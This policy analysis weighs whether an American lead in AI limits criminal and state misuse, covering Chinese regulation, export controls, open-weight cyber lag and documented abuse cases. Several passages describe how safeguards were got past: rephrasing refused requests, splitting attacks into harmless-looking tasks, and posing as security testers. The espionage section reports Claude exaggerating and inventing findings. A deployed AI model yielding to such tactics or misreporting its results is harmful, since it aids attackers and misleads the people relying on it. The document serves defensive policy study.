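The list of 31 risks begins with political offences, such as inciting people to overthrow the state or split the country. The rest covers discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of personal rights and unreliable answers. The companion rules follow a similar order. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026), an article on Xinhua's website, lists the content they ban, starting with threats to national security and the socialist system and then self-harm, the disclosure of secrets, harm to minors and emotional manipulation.

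These rules cover what a user might read or feel. The content tests do not measure whether a model can find flaws in software, help someone grow a pathogen or act against its operators, so a model that can do all three could still pass.

*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that China could easily adapt its content review to restrict models for safety reasons. This is right about the legal powers, since the CAC can already hold back a chatbot until it passes, but the tests would be harder to adapt. Finding out whether a model can help build a weapon takes specialists, who have to try many ways of getting past its refusals. A company can also satisfy the content rules partly with filters outside the model, which work in its own app but aren't included when people download the weights.

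The AI Safety Governance Framework is the official document that deals most directly with dangerous capabilities. The committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards published it in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The revised version warns that AI could spread knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, make cyberattacks easier and escape human control. The framework is advisory, so developers face no penalty for ignoring it.

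Binding requirements may follow. Latham & Watkins note that several regulators issued measures on the ethical review of AI in March 2026. In early November, an official at China's economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The official said China intended to build in security measures during development, which would go further than checking a chatbot at launch.

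Chinese developers have also made safety promises that no regulator enforces. In December 2024 seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments through an industry alliance to test their models for dangers and to study the risks of frontier AI. Zhipu had already joined the international commitments made at the Seoul AI summit that May, whose signatories promise to define what level of risk is intolerable and not to deploy a model that exceeds it. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a more detailed framework, with "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings.

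Some recent releases suggest that companies are acting on such concerns. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced Hy4's cyber capabilities before releasing the model in November 2026, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Zhipu carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3's weights. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing offensive cyber material from training is cheap and fairly effective but "not perfect". How well these models resist misuse in independent tests is discussed with the evidence on crime.

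Research output is a poor guide to China's policy aims or rules. CIW counts 812 Chinese and 394 American papers on responsible AI at selected conferences in 2025, compared with 322 and 788 a year earlier. Such an abrupt reversal may partly reflect the choice of conferences, and many such papers are about bias or interpretability, which have little to do with weapons.

### The reported plan to keep the best models closed

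In July 2026, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had spent a month meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones (summarised in The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*). Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that Reuters relied on three unnamed people, that the scope was still under discussion, and that it was unclear whether any limits would ever come into force. Yet on 14 July MacCarthy wrote that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed.

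Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model on 16 July. The next day Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "encourage open-source", but he also warned about AI's advance, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries formally proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those that companies may not export or need a licence to export (商务部, 2026). Officials had been consulting companies on the draft since the first half of the year, according to state media cited in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). The meetings that Reuters described were therefore probably part of the same process.

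Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out what the draft covers. It would ban the export of AI that writes malicious code and alters it to avoid detection, if the technology meets certain thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporters would need a licence for AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. They would also need one for the core technology of the strongest general models, including weights, source code and architecture. A model counts as one of the strongest if it meets any of these conditions:

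- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to meet the first condition. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models released since mid-2024 meet the second condition: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. Zhipu's delayed GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, would also meet it.

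The two numbers diverge because Chinese developers favour a design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. A common approximation for training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where *N* is the number of parameters active for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If every parameter had been active, the figure would have been 18 times higher. A compute threshold alone would therefore miss many large Chinese models. ChinaTalk notes that developers could get round the parameter threshold by building a model slightly smaller than 2 trillion, but the top-ten condition might still catch it. That condition is vague, since the draft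 does not name a ranking and different rankings often disagree.

The draft treats open release of the best models more gently than a private transfer, though its rules might look like a ban on open release. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, explains that the legal outcome depends on how a model goes abroad. Under the draft and the ministry's explanation of it, the rules for a model in the licensed group would work as follows.

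| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| They use it through an app, a website or an API (a connection for other software) | No export licence needed |
| The developer installs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Licence needed, possibly automatic |
| A foreign customer installs it on its own servers | Licence needed |
| The developer publishes the weights | Licence needed, possibly automatic; once public, the technology falls outside the controls |

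Automatic licensing would let exports go ahead on registration, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The ministry told reporters that it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control while encouraging open source. It gave the example of malicious code reaching "non-state actors", so its concern is partly about crime. But the AI entries that Akin lists contain no test of whether a model can help make biological or chemical weapons or whether it stays under its operators' control. The same package would ban the export of gain-of-function techniques, which make pathogens more dangerous, but that entry covers laboratory methods, not AI models.

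Although the catalogue was only a draft, the ministries made one part binding immediately. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a listed technology has had to register first, giving the recipient, the destination and the intended use. Within a week, state media announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the procedures for open release and foreign use. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registration is not a licence, although The Business Times' headline described the two companies' registration as approval. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) notes that state media did not name the models or the destination countries. MiniMax said only that its registration covered some recent and upcoming models, according to 联合早报's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*.

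Alibaba then released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, as Ding and Anderson reported in mid-November. They mention the export proposal as background but do not report that anyone ordered Alibaba to keep the model closed. Alibaba had also kept a top model closed in the spring, when other Chinese developers were still publishing their weights. Transpacifica took that as a sign of company strategy, which may also explain the latest decision.

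On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the catalogue as a proposal. The mid-year reports were therefore right that Beijing was preparing controls on its strongest models, but it has not required them to be kept closed. As Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the flow of open models, but it is not doing so. It would only have to stop granting the automatic licences.

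### How American rules compare

American states have concentrated on catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. The largest of these developers must publish a plan for managing dangers such as biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, and can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Neither law requires companies to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

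The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary. Officials have intervened more forcefully in individual cases. They restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos because it could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and for the same reason asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first as a preview for selected partners, according to The News International. MacCarthy calls this a "de-facto licensing regime", in which the government uses export controls to decide who gets which model.

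China thus has the stronger system of compulsory review, but it mostly covers content. The American states' rules cover the more dangerous capabilities but rely on companies to test for them. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the same as in the Chinese draft, so according to Epoch AI's estimates no released Chinese model had crossed it by October.

### Restraint at home and misuse abroad

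China restrains its developers for its own reasons. Domestic rules required companies to give up popular companion features at a time when American companies were not slowing down. But these service rules apply to what companies offer the public, and do not limit how much compute a company may use or how fast it may improve a model in private. They therefore give little reason to expect that Chinese developers would slow their research to match an American slowdown.

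The recent cuts to cyber capabilities are harder to interpret. They followed the proposal to ban exports of offensive cyber technology, which suggests that pressure from Beijing affects developers even before a rule is final. But American companies had been restricting their own most cyber-capable models for months, and Chinese developers can see the same dangers. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would reach a level where they could do real harm. If developers share that view, some of this caution would continue even if Beijing changed its policy.

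The rules would do less to limit misuse abroad. The 2023 measures protect the public in mainland China and do not cover services offered only to foreigners. The export proposal would not restrict foreign use through an API, and it would make open release easy for most models. Once a developer has published weights, it cannot recall the copies. ChinaTalk adds that the exemption for technology already in the public domain gives companies a reason to publish large models before the catalogue becomes final, which could briefly make the problem worse.

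The proposed ban on malicious-code technology could do more if officials interpret it broadly. Jincheng Tongda & Neal write that the classification may depend on whether a system is designed specifically or mainly for sensitive targets. On that reading, the ban would cover a specialised hacking tool but might not cover a general model that also writes good malware. If officials applied the ban to general models too, developers would have to remove dangerous cyber skills before publishing the weights. Foreign users would then download a less dangerous model, whereas most of China's present safeguards run on the developer's servers and are not part of the download.

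## Whether a lead reduces misuse by criminals and terrorists

An American lead cannot keep published models away from criminals, but it can delay the day when those models become able to do something dangerous. The case for a lead rests on what happens during the delay:

1. A dangerous capability, such as building attacks on software without human help, first appears in an American model. Its developer keeps the model on its own servers behind safeguards, and may admit only trusted customers.
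2. Defenders use the model, or what they learn about it, to repair vulnerable systems.
3. An open-weight model, probably a Chinese one, reaches the same capability, and its users can remove the safeguards.

The lead gives no protection if criminals can already misuse the guarded model, or if defenders waste the time.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes the frontier of AI from a fixed level of capability. Training the best model of the day costs more every year, but matching last year's best model keeps getting cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good laptop within a couple of years. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. A country could therefore stay ahead forever and still get only temporary protection against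 any particular kind of attack.

For this reason Toner opposes trying to keep dangerous models away from criminals indefinitely, which would require increasingly intrusive controls and still fail. She would use the buffer to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly argues that society has to adapt to dangerous capabilities as well as try to limit them.

Suppose that an open-weight model matches a guarded American model after six months, and that defenders need nine months to repair the systems at risk. Criminals then have the capability for three months before the repairs are finished. If L is the lag and R is the repair time, the period of exposure is

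E = R − L,

or zero if the repairs finish first. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Guarded model appears | Open-weight model matches it | Repairs finish | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | month 0 | month 6 | month 9 | 3 months |
| Lag of 4 months | month 0 | month 4 | month 9 | 5 months |
| Repairs take 6 months | month 0 | month 6 | month 6 | none |
| Repairs take 12 months | month 0 | month 6 | month 12 | 6 months |
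| Both models appear 2 months later | month 2 | month 8 | month 11 | 3 months |
| Only the guarded model appears 2 months later | month 2 | month 6 | month 11 | 5 months |

The last two rows matter for anyone who wants to slow down. If the open-weight developer depends on copying the American model, an American delay postpones both dates and leaves the exposure just as long. If that developer works independently, the delay shortens the buffer by the same amount. A company can avoid this by delaying only its public release and still giving defenders access on the original date.

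In practice defenders do not finish all their repairs on one day. If they fix an equal share of systems each month, two-thirds are safe when the open-weight model arrives in the starting example, and the rest become safe over the next three months. Adding up the unrepaired share over that time gives

(R − L)² / 2R,

which equals half a month of full exposure. With no lag it would be four and a half months. A six-month lag thus removes eight-ninths of the exposure even though it is shorter than the repair time. This is probably too generous to the lead, because some organisations repair late or never, and attackers look for them.

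Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can hold back the wide release of a dangerous capability, or researchers can get better at predicting such capabilities, so that defenders can start before the first guarded model exists. She warns that the buffer may be too short, or that someone may find a way to make models that are already public much better at hacking. She does not expect the approach to work against loss of control.

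### How long the buffer is for hacking

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind. The institute measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

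The two ends of the range come from different tests. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as finding a software flaw or breaking a code. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on these as the best closed models from February. The second is The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this attack as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

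Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out soon afterwards. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, in which a model must turn a known flaw in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into a working attack. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24, while the leading American models averaged 76.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 did not achieve the test's most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice on the target machine, in any of the 41 tasks. The leading American models achieved it in 20 on average.

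K3 came closer on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do that, in April. The buffer for this attack therefore lasted about three months if a single success counts as having the capability, but it had not yet ended if a model must succeed more often than not, as the two best publicly released American models did with six and seven successes in ten.

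Ten attempts are too few to estimate K3's success rate precisely, and it could be from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. But even a low rate could be enough for a criminal with many targets. At 10 per cent, someone who attacked ten similar networks would have a 65 per cent chance of breaking into at least one. Real networks should be harder to break into, since The Last Ones has no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it contains a route planted for the attacker.

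GLM-5.3, which Zhipu launched in August, was the most capable open-weight model for hacking that CAISI had tested by September. CAISI estimates that it lags by around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Barry, gives a longer estimate. Tom's Hardware reported the same 6-7 month lag for GLM-5.3, so its figure may have been for cyber skills only.

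The Straits Times also reports tests by two companies. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts and Mythos in 14 per cent, which fits a lag of about four months. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with the American models of April, but by then OpenAI had a much stronger model.

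### Safeguards on Chinese models

In the first official comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones, in September 2025, CAISI used a common technique for getting past refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8 per cent, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

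GLM-5.2 did better in July 2026. CAISI gave it 30 requests with a plainly criminal purpose, and it refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known techniques against its safeguards. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 did worse in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, where it refused none of the hacking or biology tasks. The two evaluations are compatible, because a model can refuse plainly criminal requests and still do technical work that a criminal could use.

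Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American tests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest results, from simulations at Anthropic in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts and never got past Claude's. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and chose the tests, so Claude's perfect score deserves some caution. The finding about GLM-5.3 is more reliable, because Irregular also saw no refusals when it asked the model to carry out attacks.

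Stronger refusals would help less than these comparisons suggest. As CAISI points out, people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can remove its refusals, however strong they were at first. Strong refusals mostly hinder people who use the developer's own app, where the developer can also watch for abuse and close accounts. Removing dangerous skills during training should last longer. Tencent took this approach with Hy4 and Moonshot with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but none of these tests covers either model.

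### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic gave the first version of Mythos only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 four to five months after Mythos's launch. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu's own security review took up two weeks of that time.

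This is the best evidence that a lead can help against crime. Defenders had a tool that criminals lacked, and they used it to find many flaws. If Moonshot or Zhipu had been the first to build a model like Mythos and had published the weights immediately, criminals would have had access to it at the same time as defenders.

It is harder to say how much safer anyone became. The figure comes from Anthropic, and it counts the flaws found without showing how many were fixed. After someone finds a flaw, the software's maker has to write a repair and every organisation that uses the software has to install it, which usually takes longer than finding the flaw. Without the number of completed repairs, nobody can tell whether four or five months was most of the time needed for repairs or a small part of it.

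Another buffer began in September and has not yet ended. On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, in every completed run. Zero Energy has much stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route for the attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

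OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. If open-weight models again need four to seven months to catch up, one will have the same ability between January and April 2027. A company that first heard of the danger on 1 December would have one to four months to prepare. AISI cautioned in July that the lag it had measured might not hold after last spring's sudden jumps in capability, so the date could be later.

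The result is also less alarming because the test conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' security features, and no human defenders were on duty. A mistake in the network's set-up also let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but he still told organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

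### Which models criminals use

Outside simulations, the largest body of evidence on how criminals use AI concerns ARTEX, a free program that lets an AI model plan and carry out a computer break-in. A developer published it in July 2026 for authorised security tests and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), the FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August, and that some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

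ARTEX has no model of its own. Users connect it to one, such as Claude, GPT, Grok, DeepSeek, GLM or Kimi. The FBI examined copies that attackers controlled and found that Chinese models were the most common, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. The bureau attributed this to the models' ability, low price and lack of visible guardrails.

That directly supports the premise that criminals prefer less guarded Chinese models, though it covers only one tool. *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that The Record identified the tool's developer as a Chinese engineer, so its users may already have been more familiar with Chinese models. The FBI's statement also does not separate the effect of weaker guardrails from that of lower prices. AISI calculated that, at the companies' listed prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19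 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Many criminals would choose the cheaper model even if both had the same safeguards.

Criminals use American models too. According to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026), a Chinese-speaking attacker combined ARTEX with agents from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack three South Korean banks and expose the personal data of about 67,000 people. In a separate case, South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The group stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX.

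The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon found an operation that stole other customers' access keys for AI models and used them to pay for hunting more keys. It also reports that Amazon linked the wider ARTEX activity, with moderate confidence, to several groups connected with China. Some of those groups may work for the state, and some of the other incidents in the FBI's warning involve suspected government hackers, so not all of these incidents are evidence about crime. Stolen keys weaken any rule about who may use a guarded model, because the developer sees a legitimate customer's account.

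The FBI found that criminals were already doing damage with cheap models well behind the frontier, which does not fit the idea that they are waiting for open-weight models to reach it. ARTEX looks like the development Toner feared, a new technique that makes existing models more dangerous. The FBI also found ARTEX especially good at exploiting neglected systems such as supplier portals and old services, while the defenders with early access to Mythos worked on critical software. A longer American lead would have protected those systems only if their owners had used the time to repair them.

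NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX control panels in early November, and that the real number of installations is probably far higher. The count does not show how many belonged to criminals. The evidence is also too recent to show whether AI has increased total crime or has mainly given existing criminals a faster method.

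### Open weights on both sides

For criminals, the relevant lag is between the most capable guarded model and the most capable open-weight model from any country. These are usually the leading American and Chinese models, but they do not have to be. OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss, and Bessent wants more open American models. If an American company published the weights of a frontier model with strong hacking skills, the lag would disappear even though the United States was still well ahead of China. The lag would grow if Alibaba and others kept their best models closed, even if the American lead did not change.

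So far the danger from American open releases is mostly hypothetical. Every model that AISI and CAISI identified in 2026 as the strongest open-weight model for hacking was Chinese. But a government that relied on a lead in AI to protect people from criminals would also need a policy on its own country's open models.

Open models also help defenders, as Anthropic's researchers acknowledge. A bank or hospital can run one on its own machines without sending sensitive code to another company, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November comparison by the Israeli firm A Security, which planted 14 flaws in each of a set of web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of them per run, more than any of the five American models tested. It cost 81 cents per confirmed flaw, compared with $9.54 to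 $31.85 for the American models.

The test supports a narrower claim than its headline. It included no Claude model and neither version of Astra, and finding a flaw in a small web application is easier than attacking Chrome, where Kimi K3 did badly. A Security sells AI security services and measured the models inside its own system. Even so, a small organisation that cannot join a programme like Glasswing may be better off with a cheap open model than with none.

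Open release does not favour defenders overall, though, because criminals get the same model on the same terms on the same day. They can also exploit a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders still have to repair it. Giving defenders early access and publishing the weights later would provide them with both a head start and an open model. Zhipu's two-week delay was a small step in that direction, but most repairs take much longer.

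### Biological weapons

The evidence on biology comes from tests rather than recorded attacks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models in its comparison, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a confident wrong answer would count against GLM-5.2 even though it would be of little use to a terrorist.

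A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested whether AI models help untrained people do laboratory work. It involved 153 novices and found no significant effect on its main outcome. This is reassuring evidence about the models of its time because the trial measured what people managed to do in the laboratory, whereas most earlier worries were based on how well models answer questions.

But a trial of this size could easily miss an effect that would still matter across many would-be attackers. If half the participants had an AI model and only 5 per cent of the others succeeded, the success rate in the AI group would have to be roughly three times as high for the difference to be statistically significant.

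The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are far behind those of late 2026, and no comparable trial has tested the newer ones. Because its participants were novices, it cannot show how much AI would help a trained biologist who lacks one piece of expertise. It also cannot show whether Chinese models are more dangerous than American ones. Its results make it less likely that a novice could have made a weapon with a chatbot in 2025, but they are much weaker evidence about 2027.

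Toner thought this buffer had already begun when she wrote her essay, citing OpenAI's warning that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The trial suggests that the warning came early, as defenders should want.

A lead of a few months helps less in biology than in computing, because the defences take longer to build. Toner's examples include vaccines that work against many viruses, stocks of protective equipment and better monitoring of disease. If preparations took three years and proceeded at a steady pace, a six-month lag would remove less than a third of the exposure, compared with eight-ninths in the nine-month example. A one-year lag would still leave 44 per cent of the exposure. Some measures could work sooner, such as requiring companies that synthesise DNA to screen their orders. Screening would also stop a terrorist who had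 used an American model.

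## Whether a lead reduces misuse by governments

It is harder to keep AI from governments than from criminals, because a large state can have its own companies build the models it wants. People who say that an American lead still limits misuse by governments are concerned with repression at home, espionage and military coercion. A lead can't affect all three in the same way. A police force's ability to watch its own citizens depends on how good its models are, regardless of what other countries have, while success in hacking or war depends more on how a country's models compare with its opponent's. An American lead could therefore protect American networks without reducing repression in Xinjiang.

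### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) states the claim most fully. It argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which limited how much they could do, and that powerful AI may remove this limit. It then describes two scenarios for the year 2028.

In one scenario, Washington has tightened chip controls and curbed distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China doesn't have the equivalent of a 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030. Defenders use that time to fix the vulnerabilities that Chinese hackers rely on, the American advantage deters aggression, and Beijing has more reason to negotiate about safety. In the other scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and the state adopts them in its army, security services and economy faster than democracies do. Chinese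 military hackers have got further into critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries.

In the bad scenario in Anthropic's paper, Chinese models lag by roughly as much as Epoch AI's scores showed in 2026. Anthropic is therefore asking for a lead about two to five times as long as the current one, and its paper gives little support to politicians who only want to maintain the current lead. China also gains the advantage in that scenario while its models are still slightly worse, so even on Anthropic's account a lead in models may not be enough.

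Besides chip controls, the paper recommends that the government act against distillation and promote exports of American AI, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in those measures too. That interest doesn't make the scenarios wrong, but they are illustrations, and the paper does not estimate how much repression or espionage a longer lead would prevent.

### Surveillance

The evidence on surveillance is unusually concrete, because officials and contractors did some of the work on Anthropic's own servers. In its September threat report, Anthropic describes several Chinese operations that it shut down between January and July 2026:

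- A city's cyber police unit used Claude to query a government surveillance database and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents.
- A user with links to a police academy had Claude name ten private citizens for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring. Claude refused an earlier request for a report and gave in when the user rephrased it.
- A local state security bureau wrote a staff manual on using AI. It also asked Claude for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.
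- An office that gathers intelligence on religious groups had replaced many teams of analysts with a single office and an AI assistant, which produced thousands of investigations a month.
- Someone who spoke no Arabic used Claude to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that this was a contractor for Chinese state security.

The surveillance cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none involved the stronger Fable or Mythos. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) concludes that governments did not need the most powerful models. This is probably right, but the choice of models doesn't prove it, because Opus was the best Claude model these users could get for most of the period. Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June and never offered Mythos to the public.

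The tasks are better evidence. Claude translated posts, ranked them by political sensitivity and filled in report templates, and one contractor's system processed only about 15 to 30 news articles a day. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI was making surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. He also said some users had moved to open models when Anthropic's safeguards hindered them.

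The case of Mali shows how little a government needs to build a mass surveillance system. One consultant, probably working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to design a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. He had the warrant requirement removed from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. The finished system runs on local models in Mali, so Anthropic could ban the consultant but could not switch it off.

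China had extensive surveillance before it had capable language models. In Xinjiang, security agencies combined facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. Cheung describes a more recent project at a state-owned electronics group. Its engineers used distillation to shrink security models until they could run inside street cameras and recognise faces in poor light, a purpose for which a small model is better than a frontier one.

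An American lead therefore does little for people under surveillance in China. Slower Chinese progress might help them, which is a reason for chip controls, but models China already has can do much of the surveillance work. The religious affairs case lends some support to Anthropic's fear that AI will replace human enforcers, but nobody has observed a longer American lead slowing that change.

Anthropic also expects that widespread American AI would make it harder for authoritarian states to violate rights. Its own cases are mixed evidence for this. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but its safeguards worked less well when he split the work into small, innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic also linked officials of the United Arab Emirates, a close American partner, with high confidence to an operation against critics of the country's conduct in Sudan.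 American models do have an advantage in that the company can sometimes see the abuse and stop it.

### Espionage

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirmed that the hackers had broken into a handful of them. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to run the campaign.

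The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They then divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. A person chose the target, and Claude mapped its network, looked for a weakness and wrote code to exploit it. After a person approved the break-in, Claude collected passwords, moved through the network and sorted the stolen data by its value to intelligence officers.

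Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In its example of one break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. But Claude exaggerated and sometimes invented findings, for instance by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had "high confidence" that a state-sponsored group was responsible. Outsiders largely have to trust the company on this, since its report contains no technical evidence for the attribution. The account of what Claude did is more reliable because Anthropic had its own system's records.

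This case counts against the simple claim that a lead reduces misuse. The United States was ahead, but the Chinese group used an American model. The outcome depended on who could get access to the model and whether its safeguards worked. Access through an American company did help in one way, because Anthropic noticed the campaign, spent ten days mapping it, banned the accounts and warned victims.

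A similar group could now avoid that scrutiny. The hackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools, which Claude coordinated. In AISI's simulated network attack, the open-weight GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, an American model released after the campaign. If a state ran such a model on its own machines, no American company would see how it was being used.

A lead should help more against attacks that require previously unknown software flaws, because defenders can look for the flaws first. Anthropic says that with Mythos, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. It adds that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, Beijing would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure. The bugs were fixed, but the claim about Beijing is a counterfactual, which the espionage already on record makes plausible. The chance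 to fix flaws before an adversary can exploit them is the best reason to think that a lead limits misuse by governments.

Misuse by many other states does not depend on the size of the US lead over China. Russia has no developer near the frontier, but Anthropic found a Russian-speaking operator using Claude in attacks on more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic considers his methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage. AI agents checked whether security products had detected his malware and, if so, rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it.

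Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in November 2026 that by 2028 China, Russia and others may regularly use AI in cyberattacks for geopolitical ends, according to Таралеж's *Китай обвини Великобритания, че използва киберзаплахите като претекст за ограничаване на AI*. China's foreign ministry called the accusations speculative and said Britain was using them as a pretext to restrict Chinese AI.

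### Military uses

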